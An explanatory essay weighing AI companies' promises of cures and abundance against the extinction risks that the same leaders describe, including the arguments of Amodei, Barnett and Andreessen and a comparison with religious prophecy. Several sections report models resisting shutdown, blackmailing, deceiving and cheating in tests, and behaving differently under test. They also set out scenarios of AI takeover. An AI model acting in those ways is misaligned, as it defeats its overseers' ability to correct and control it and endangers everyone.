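# Do Promises of an AI Utopia Excuse Recklessness? The Critics, the Replies and the Evidence

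## The promises, the danger and the charge

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are all trying to build it, and their leaders have said it could cure most diseases, greatly lengthen life and make goods and services plentiful. The same leaders have said it could kill everyone. Critics hold that the promises are overblown or self-interested, and that the companies use them to excuse endangering the whole public. Defenders reply that the benefits are real and that people will die waiting if the technology comes late.

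The dispute intensified in November 2026, when Anthropic went public and ended its first trading day worth $1.75 trillion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). During the sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that cancer and Alzheimer's disease could be gone in under a decade. This is a benefit claim, meaning a claim that advanced AI will bring some large good. People were making such claims long before there were AI companies to invest in.

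### The promises in date order

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, and the physician Terry Grossman gave their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage* the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. They planned to stay healthy with existing medicine until biotechnology, and later nanotechnology, could repair the body faster than it ages. A year later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would completely transform human life by 2045.

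Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked more about abundance than about medicine. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) he argued that AI would drive the cost of much labour towards zero and make most goods cheap. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in early November 2026, saying that AI could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

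Musk told the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 to expect a "universal high income" and no shortage of goods or services. According to NDTV's paraphrase, he has also claimed that everyone will get medical care as good as the US president's.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. Soon afterwards he told *Wired* that advanced AI should bring "an era of maximum human flourishing", in which people would settle the galaxy, and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." Futurism's report on the interview said he saw a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving within 5 to 10 years. Since 2030 is at the early end of that range, his promise is more optimistic than his forecast.

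Amodei, who has a doctorate in biology, has repeatedly made the most detailed claims about AI's benefits. He gave the fullest version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagined "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running in millions of copies. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology and more talent would find them sooner. Cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers would probably persist. Medicine would prevent Alzheimer's, but might not reverse existing damage. Most mental illness could "probably be cured". For heart disease he predicted only better treatment. The human lifespan would double to about 150 years. He warned that he had used no rigorous method and that his predictions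 would almost certainly be wrong in their details.

In 2026 he returned to the subject at least six times, in person or through his company:

- In July he told STAT, a health news site, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, as IBTimes UK noted in *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.
- In August he wrote on X that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", a post that CBS News quoted in *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. He also wrote that month that talk of AI curing cancer is a cliché and that "most people think it is deceptive", according to Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*.
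- In October Anthropic filed its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering to buyers. In it the company wrote of AI "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and named cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease among them.
- On 10 November Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors. Amodei listed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", the line from which Financial Express took its headline, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.
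- On 13 November, at an event that the bank JPMorgan Chase hosted, he said that "Anthropic tends to under promise and over deliver" and does not go around announcing which problems it will solve. Gomez, in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, reported the remark.
- On 19 November, the first day of trading, he said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He cautioned that results so far were early and that clinical trials still take time, according to Business Today, in *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

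The deadline in the video matches the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. There he pictured all of his cures arriving 7 to 12 years later if powerful AI came quickly, which means between 2031 and 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also runs out in 2036. But the essay starts the clock only once powerful AI exists and gives each disease its own outlook, while the much-quoted sentence from the video omits that condition and gives four very different illnesses the same outlook. Amodei did say "if we do this right" elsewhere in the video, and nine days later most of the hedges were back. The hedged version is the fairer test of whether he is right about biology, but the unhedged one matters more for judging how the company uses the claim, since investors heard that one during the sale.

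### The danger the same people describe

Much of the fear concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. An aligned system does what people actually ask of it, as Vox explained in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Anthropic's own filing gives examples of misalignment: models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" so that people keep them running, according to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such behaviour is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could end in catastrophe if the system is more capable than its overseers. Catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all or most people or permanently takes control from them.

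Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk has repeatedly put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% to 20%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, Mint reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Four months later he wrote in a 38-page essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2026, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

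Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct. According to The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the decade, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported the same figure.

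These percentages measure different things. By "really, really badly" Amodei meant existential threats but also severe misuse and destabilised societies, so his estimate of catastrophe in the strict sense could be well under 25%. Hubinger meant the death of every human being, and he gave only a lower bound. Both numbers are personal judgments, too imprecise for fine arithmetic. Still, they are large, and Hubinger's covers nearly the same ten years in which Amodei, his chief executive, expects the cures.

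The prospectus contains both forecasts. Anthropic told buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and gave 93 of 335 pages to risks of every kind. Some of that is routine, since American law requires companies to disclose risks, and Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250 pages to risks.

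### Four claims inside one charge

Critics who accuse AI leaders of enticing people with promises of utopia usually make several accusations at once. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

One criticism is that the promises go beyond the evidence in their size, timing or certainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, said that the November video contained overpromises "that would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos, and a jury convicted her of defrauding its investors. Several heads of drug companies also reject the timetable. Whether the promises are inflated depends on facts about drug development and what AI can do.

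Critics who call the promises speculative are saying that nobody can know whether they will come true. Amodei's forecast depends on a machine that did not exist when he wrote, and he said that the essay consisted of guesses. Those guesses may turn out right, or even too modest. A critic who says that nobody can know when cancer will be cured cannot also claim to know that ten years is too short. The two complaints are compatible if critics are objecting to the confidence of the promises, because a guess should be worded tentatively and "these will be relics" is not.

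Critics also say that the promises serve the people who make them, and they clearly can. Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues reported in *Growth-slowdown dynamics* that Anthropic pointed to AI's potential to cure diseases in some of its meetings with investors. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the offering to $22.7 billion on the afternoon of the first trading day, although he and his co-founders have voluntarily pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, called the claims "insane things to say in an IPO pitch". But people make the same accusation about the warnings. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that some in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the dangers to help Anthropic's reputation and business. If promises and warnings are both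 good for business, the business motive is not a reason to disbelieve one more than the other.

The most serious claim is that AI leaders use the promises to excuse a risk to other people. This moral accusation would stand even if every promise came true, because a real benefit does not by itself entitle anyone to endanger strangers. But it holds only if someone has actually offered the benefit as a reason to run the risk. Amodei argued nearly the reverse in 2024. He called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future, which makes the cures a reason to deal with the danger. Critics can answer that he kept building AI anyway, which is a point about his conduct that research in cancer biology can't settle.

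### Why a self-serving claim can still be true

A roofer inspects an old house and tells the owner that the roof needs replacing. He will earn thousands if she believes him. She has good reason to be wary, but the roof may still need replacing.

To see how wary she should be, suppose 30 of every 100 roofs of that age need replacing, and this roofer recommends the work for 90% of the bad roofs and 60% of the sound ones. Out of 100 houses, he recommends it for 27 with bad roofs and 42 with sound ones, so the chance that he is right when he recommends it is 27 in 69, or about 39%. That is a little better than the 30% she started with. If an inspector who earns nothing from the job catches the same 27 bad roofs but wrongly condemns only 7 sound ones, the chance that he is right is 27 in 34, or about 79%. If a roofer tells every customer to replace the roof, the chance stays at 30%.

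In that last case the roofer's word is worthless because he profits from saying the roof is bad, but to conclude from this that the roof is fine would be the genetic fallacy, which treats where a belief came from as proof that it is false. The sensible response is to discount his word and inspect the roof. If he has photographed a rotten beam, the photograph is as good as one taken by anyone else, provided that it shows her beam.

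Amodei's confidence in a video for investors should be discounted, because it rests on his word and he stands to gain if they believe him. His argument about how biology advances doesn't depend on his word, since other biologists can examine it. His admission in July that the promised pace had not arrived deserves more weight than his assurances, because he was selling the promise and had little to gain from admitting this.

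The roofer may sincerely believe that the roof needs replacing because he dwelt on the cracked tiles and hurried past the good ones. That is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Or he may have decided to sell her a roof before he saw the house, and then told her, and perhaps himself, that he was doing it for her children's safety. That is rationalization, which means giving a reason for a choice that was made from another motive. Motivated reasoning makes a belief less reliable, but a rationalization can rest on a true belief, since the children may well be safer under a new roof.

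Critics who say AI leaders use cures as an excuse are accusing them of rationalization. The test is whether those leaders would keep building AI if the cures proved out of reach. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei traced the company's mission to the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later. If the account is sincere, it gives him a motive other than money, which weakens the accusation. But it also gives him a strong reason to want the forecast of cures to be true, so it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

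## The case that the benefits justify the risk

The defenders' case starts from Amodei's 2024 forecast about medicine, which he followed in 2026 with an essay on AI's dangers. Other defenders, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, argue that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved.

### How a century of biology might fit into a decade

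In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "powerful AI" that could do anything a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and running laboratory robots. Each copy could work alone for weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls millions of these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei doesn't expect his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to transform the world in days, because experiments and construction take time. He also rejects the view that extra intelligence would hardly help. To find a position in between, he borrows the economic idea of a marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains little by hiring an eleventh pilot. Similarly, extra intelligence adds less and less to research once something else limits the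 work, so Amodei expects that even AI that designs better AI would speed up science less than people might imagine.

He names five things that can hold the work up:

- Cells and animals grow at their own speed. An animal experiment can take months, and a long-term study of people can take decades.
- Researchers may lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
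- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as do the rules on clinical trials.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He thinks intelligence can eventually find ways around these limits, except for physical laws. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals.

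His estimate of the speed-up comes from the history of biology. He thinks that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools that open up many lines of work, such as cheap genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes that more talent would produce more of them, because the same few researchers often make several, and because many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at the same time. From this he guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

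This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, but weak evidence for the number ten. Amodei looks only at discoveries that succeeded, so his examples leave out equally gifted people who spent their careers on ideas that failed. CRISPR also looks easy to spot in hindsight.

Amodei stops at a tenfold speed-up because experiments take time, however intelligent the AI running them. Laboratories could test many treatments side by side, but they would still have to wait for each experiment to finish, just as a bakery with a hundred ovens still needs forty minutes to bake its first loaf. So he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

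The forecast therefore depends on how long the wait is, and much of the wait for a new drug is testing on people. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to discover and ten to test. Discovering it ten times faster cuts the total from twenty years to eleven, which is still outside Amodei's window. He needs the testing to shrink too, and he argues that it would. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a few extra months of life takes a huge study. A large effect can be detected sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He assumes about a year for each drug.

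The COVID vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was spreading so fast that a trial could compare infections within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's could take years, however good the drug is, because the disease develops slowly. Amodei accepts this point for ageing, noting that people might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it. He hopes researchers will find reliable signs of ageing that they can measure sooner. His timetable is more believable for a drug that shrinks tumours than for one that adds decades to life.

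He also compares the forecast with what people might achieve without AI. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64% over fifty years and 87% over a century. Much of the 95% reduction he thinks possible would therefore come from speeding up an existing trend.

He is less sure of the benefits outside medicine. He is hopeful but not confident that AI can make poor countries rich, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace.

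### If nobody can stop it

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes what happens if everything goes right, so it cannot by itself justify running a risk. Amodei turned to what could go wrong in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the 38-page essay that contained his warning about "real danger". It appeared on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, turn up somewhere in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile and whether a terrorist or dictator could use them. She would also worry about mass unemployment and unforeseen shocks.

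He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", and thinks that humanity's odds are good if people act carefully. He disagrees that a trained system could never turn on its makers, because developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also disagrees that catastrophe is inevitable, because in his experience neat theories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong. His own worry rests only on the unpredictability of training, which he expects to give some systems strange aims. Some of those aims will be both persistent and destructive, and a capable enough system could pursue them against everyone.

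His reason for building anyway is that stopping is "fundamentally untenable". The recipe for powerful AI is simple, he says, so if one company gives up, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies gave up, authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. The most he thinks possible is to deny those states advanced chips, which might give the democracies a lead of a few years to spend on building more carefully. (Later in 2026 he himself called for a slower pace.)

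If other companies will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, they will also bring the cures, so the cures can't justify Anthropic's part in the work. Anthropic can take credit only for the difference it makes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it, because rivals copy its precautions. Then Anthropic does good by taking part. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry and the risk rises to 22%, it does harm, unless the cures arrive enough sooner to make up for it. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. Amodei's essay also gives a reason for concern. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain itself, and a company that advertises the prize makes restraint harder.

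### The cost of waiting

If people can slow AI down, the benefits matter again, because some people will die before the delayed cures arrive. Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case most bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to income, and that AI would give everyone more of it. Every scientist would have an AI collaborator, and people could take on problems as large as curing all diseases. He called developing AI "a moral obligation". He also thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. In his view, China treats the technology as a means of authoritarian control and wants to spread that use around the world, as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts.

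That October, Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". By that reasoning, releasing a technology that kills people must be at least as bad. Andreessen avoids this conclusion only because he doesn't believe that AI could set out to kill everyone.

Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has a more careful argument that still works if the danger is real. He wants to speed AI up mainly for the billions of people alive today, who could gain better medicine and much greater wealth. This is close to the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. But Barnett's reason is that nobody can predict how a decision today will affect later generations, not that those generations count for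 nothing. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years.

Barnett says the usual argument for delay depends on such claims, and he traces it to *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If humanity survives and settles space, far more than 10^23 people might eventually live. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would then be worth more than saving everyone alive today. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and might build a civilisation of its own. He thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but would not leave the universe empty. He argues that counting it as the loss of the whole future favours the human species for its own sake.

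Some of Barnett's readers replied that they value human civilisation above whatever might replace it, and that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would have any moral value. Barnett answers that nobody knows that it would lack moral value either. These readers can argue for delay without settling this, because the risk to people alive today may be reason enough. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average.

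Barnett accepts that comparison and applies it to two cases. He would take a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. One percentage point of risk equals 80 million expected deaths. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, which looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million over ten years. That is still far more than 80 million, so his answer holds if AI would have saved most of those people.

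By the same sum, if AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save lives in expectation if it cut the risk by more than three quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, a cut of about a fifth of a point would be enough. So people who expect slower or smaller medical gains should be more willing to wait. These figures count deaths, whereas Bostrom's later model counts years of life.

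Barnett has also suggested that speeding up looks like the practical choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. But the size of the risk matters less than how much a delay would reduce it. There is a strong reason to wait if a year of safety research would cut the risk from 3% to 1%, but none if the risk is 15% and waiting can't lower it.

He thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because people make technologies safer by using them. Engineers improved planes and lifts by finding out what went wrong and fixing it, and he expects AI to go the same way. This is a good argument against a long pause in which nobody uses the technology, but a poor one for going faster, since learning from mistakes takes time and acceleration leaves less time between systems. The argument also assumes that each mistake leaves most people alive to learn from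 it, as a plane crash does.

A compromise would be to speed up narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which are built for one kind of task, and slow down general systems such as large language models, which can do many. Barnett doubts that this would bring the cures. He says more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because hospitals also needed an industry that could supply liquid helium. He thinks medicine advances with the whole economy, and that only general systems could speed up so much of it. He accepts that the abilities that make these systems useful also make them dangerous.

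### The deaths that nobody sees

Defenders also accuse their critics of overlooking the harm done by delay. If a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, she will see its victims on the news, but if she holds back a good drug for a year, the patients who die in the meantime and their families don't know that it would have saved them. Amodei makes a similar complaint about the COVID vaccines, which took nine months. If two months would have been enough, people died during the other seven because the vaccines had not been approved. Barnett likewise argues that caution is a choice with its own downsides, and that it usually means forcing other people to hold back too.

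They also say that critics take past progress for granted. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, by Amodei's figures, and smallpox has been eradicated. Andreessen credits technology with solving one problem after another, from darkness to pandemics. Critics who have never had to fear smallpox may find it easier than patients with fatal diseases to say that new medicine can wait.

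The accusation is fair to anyone who talks as if delay did no harm. It doesn't apply to a critic who counts the deaths from delay and still thinks the danger is greater, as Barnett himself would if a delay improved safety enough. Critics can add that research can resume after a needless delay, whereas extinction is permanent. But resuming research wouldn't help the people who died during the delay.

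The history of medicine shows that the benefits of AI could be enormous. It is much less useful for judging the danger, because no vaccine ever put all of humanity at risk. The writer Alan Jacobs objected, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, that its list of what human intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons.

### Denying the danger or paying for it

Some defenders think AI poses almost no danger, while others accept a danger in exchange for the benefits. The charge of using utopia to excuse recklessness properly applies only to the second group. Someone who sincerely believes that AI is safe may be badly wrong about the risk, but isn't using cures to excuse it. Barnett belongs partly in each group, since he thinks the risk is very low but would knowingly accept some risk for the sake of people alive today. Amodei takes the danger more seriously than Barnett does, but says that no company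 can remove it by stopping.

Andreessen denies the danger outright. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen also promises AI tutors of infinite compassion in the same essay. And a system can pursue a goal without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense, as a chess program does when it takes its opponent's queen. If the goal is a bad one, the system can do harm.

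Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a better version of the denial in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They open by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. A slowdown could cost them money, so their arguments deserve more weight than their confidence.

Barnett and colleagues were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that today's training methods will produce AI that has alien aims and kills everyone in pursuit of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, arguing that what a trained AI will want is as impossible to predict as people's love of ice cream would have been from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution shapes a mind only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection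 in the network. They think training is closer to bringing up a child, whose values people can often predict. For example, a child from a culture that condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

Barnett and his co-authors object mainly to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed people in tests or praised Hitler, but Barnett and his co-authors reply that those are human failings, and rare ones. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this reveals little about its real aims, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that, by that logic, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They conclude that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

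They also dispute the claim that humanity will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist some human control but can't take over the world. They say Microsoft is in that position now, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone. During that stage, developers could find and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

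These are good objections to the certainty in the book's title, but they are much weaker against the claim that the risk is large enough to worry about. A system with human failings and far more power than any human could still be dangerous, just as an ambitious or vengeful person with that much power would be. We would expect today's models to behave well if alignment is going well, but also if it will fail only once a system is strong enough to win. The evidence so far can't rule out the second possibility, so the prediction that step-by-step repair will keep working is also untested for systems that strong.

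Step-by-step repair also depends on faults showing up while people can still fix them. Amodei warns that they may not, because models behave differently in different circumstances, and a fault that arises in training may stay hidden during tests or small-scale use. People don't need to test a colleague who brings in biscuits, because they have known many colleagues, but nobody has yet met a superintelligence. Amodei's worry doesn't depend on AI having alien aims or on the comparison with evolution, so it would still apply even if Barnett and his co-authors were right about both.

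## The comparison with religious prophecy

Barnett and his co-authors complain that nothing could count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of doom. People have often made the same complaint about religion, and several critics of the AI industry make it about the promises of cures and abundance. These critics describe AI utopianism as a secular eschatology, a version of the religious doctrine about the end of the present world and what follows it, with a machine in God's place.

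### Monks, engineers and uploaded minds

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the Western enthusiasm for invention back about a thousand years, when monks were dreaming of the millennium. He argued that many inventors and explorers believed the world would soon end and that people could regain through knowledge what Adam had lost in Eden. According to Kirkus Reviews, Columbus took the Orinoco for a river of Paradise and expected the end within a century or so. Noble found similar hopes in the history of atomic weapons, space travel and AI. He meant "literally and historically" that technology and religion had grown up together, in a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes at length.

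Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have reversed the order, and that religion was often a rationalization for an interest in technology that people already had. On this view, people wanted better tools, and in a Christian society they had to show that true religion approved, or others might suspect them of worldliness or even magic. Inventors' pious remarks can't settle which came first, because a monk who loved machines would have thanked God for them in either case.

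The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison more exact in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which he expanded into a book of the same name (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation, and found the same features in both.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
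| A flawed world | Believers feel like strangers in it | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| A break that is near | God will soon step in | Computers will soon overtake people |
| A perfect world | God sets up a heavenly kingdom | Machine intelligence spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | The saved receive purified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |

Even the timetable is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) notes that Moravec and Kurzweil also expect an earthly paradise before biological life ends.

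The comparison fits the people who now run AI companies less closely. Hassabis, who expects people to settle the galaxy, fits it fairly well. Amodei promises treatments for particular diseases and a lifespan of about 150 years, so people would keep their own bodies and eventually die. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he also called it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms.

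### Becker's case against technological salvation

The science journalist Adam Becker updated the comparison in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), which calls Silicon Valley's creed the "ideology of technological salvation". The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) that its followers believe technology can solve every problem and growth never has to stop. They also believe they can transcend the human condition, and Becker argues that this belief lets them ignore scarcity, conventional morality and death (reproduced in Kritik Bakis, *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, 2025).

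Many of Becker's physical objections concern Mars, where Musk wants a million people to be living by 2050. In Truthdig's interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker says that Mars has no breathable air, poisonous soil, too little gravity and too much radiation. Musk wants a refuge in case an asteroid hits Earth, but Becker replies that more asteroids hit Mars, and that Earth was still the nicer planet after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. By Becker's count, no space mission has carried more than eight people. Even with a hundred on each ship, moving a million would take 10,000 voyages of at least six months each.

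A reviewer of Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) in The Space Review accused him of confusing what nobody can do now with what nobody can ever do. An engineer in 1925, for example, could not have built an F-35 fighter jet. The reviewer also noted that Becker wrongly blames the lack of space colonies partly on the failure of the mass driver, a machine for launching material from the Moon, when nobody has ever built one for that purpose.

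The main accusation is only partly fair. Becker wrote that a large city on Mars "probably isn't possible", and he told Truthdig that he does not claim people will never live there. But he also wrote, without qualification, "We aren't leaving the Earth". Another reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks' page for *More Everything Forever*, welcomed the book as a reality check but doubted that most technologists are as blinkered as Becker sometimes suggests.

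Becker's physical arguments against living on Mars are a good reply to Musk but a poor one to Amodei, because curing cancer doesn't depend on settling Mars. Farrell admired the book, but noted that Becker writes little in it about AI as a working technology, such as the programs that model how proteins fold. Becker's claims about AI's limits have dated quickly. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* repeats his example of ChatGPT claiming that people in Spain can see the Eiffel Tower. That was a silly mistake, but it is little evidence of what later systems can do.

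### How a paradise could excuse recklessness

Noble thought that religious hopes made engineers careless. He wrote that they were lost in their reveries and had shown "blithe disregard" for the harmful uses of their work. This describes Andreessen better than it does Amodei, who takes the danger seriously. Someone who sees a danger clearly needs a reason to accept it, and an infinite reward would be a very powerful reason.

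Blaise Pascal made the best-known argument of this kind in the seventeenth century. A person who bets on God might win eternal happiness and can lose only finite pleasures, so he should bet on God even if God probably doesn't exist. The same argument can be made for building a machine that has a probability *p* of bringing endless life and otherwise does a finite amount of harm, *H*. The expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *H*. This is infinite however small *p* is and however large *H* is, even if *H* stands for the death of everyone alive.

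The comparison also extends to hell. Farrell recounts a notorious thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, in which a future AI condemns people to eternal torment if they knew it might exist and didn't do everything they could to bring it about.

But Pascal's calculation can't be used to choose between plans, because a 1% chance of paradise has the same infinite value as a 90% chance. Choosing the plan more likely to reach paradise would be the obvious fix, and the argument would then no longer favour haste. If building AI now has an 80% chance of success and building it in twenty years has a 90% chance, people should wait, because a reward that lasts forever loses no value by starting late. An infinite reward could justify letting people die during those twenty years, but not accepting a lower chance of reaching it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* leads to a similar conclusion for a future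 whose value is enormous but finite.

Haste makes more sense for someone who might miss the reward. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts the transformation will come. If everyone still alive then can live forever, even a short delay could deprive a man of his age of an endless life. His grandchildren could wait another twenty years for a safer machine, so he would be asking them to share a risk taken mainly for his benefit.

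Amodei's promises don't support this argument. A lifespan of 150 years is finite, so a large enough risk would outweigh it. The argument applies better to promises of immortality, such as Brockman's suggestion that AI could make death a choice.

People can use a date that is always near to excuse neglect as well as haste. If superintelligence will fix the climate in ten years, spending money on the climate today looks wasteful. Much of Becker's complaint is that visions of a limitless future distract people from global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war. This charge of recklessness would hold even if AI itself were harmless.

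Becker also told Truthdig that these ideas give technologists "all kinds of excuses" to do what they already want to do. This isn't necessarily an accusation of bad faith, because people can sincerely believe their own excuses. Becker argues in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* that the billionaires' visions of the future are central to how they see the world and are not just a distraction.

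The writer Ian Bogost worries about a different excuse. According to The Frailest Thing, he thinks people who treat computers as gods come to see technological change as inevitable, and so hold nobody responsible for it. Amodei also says that nobody can stop AI, but his reasons are claims about politics, which other people can check and perhaps do something about.

### Whether likeness to religion shows error

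Rejecting a promise because it descends from a religious one would be the genetic fallacy. Some of the ventures that Noble links to religious hopes produced real results. Columbus reached the Orinoco, though he wrongly believed it flowed from Paradise. The atomic bomb worked, and the space programme reached the Moon.

Religious hopes may even help people succeed. Farrell recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists worked hard and saved because they feared damnation, and so built up the capital for the modern economy. He raises the possibility that the dream of eternal life similarly persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative.

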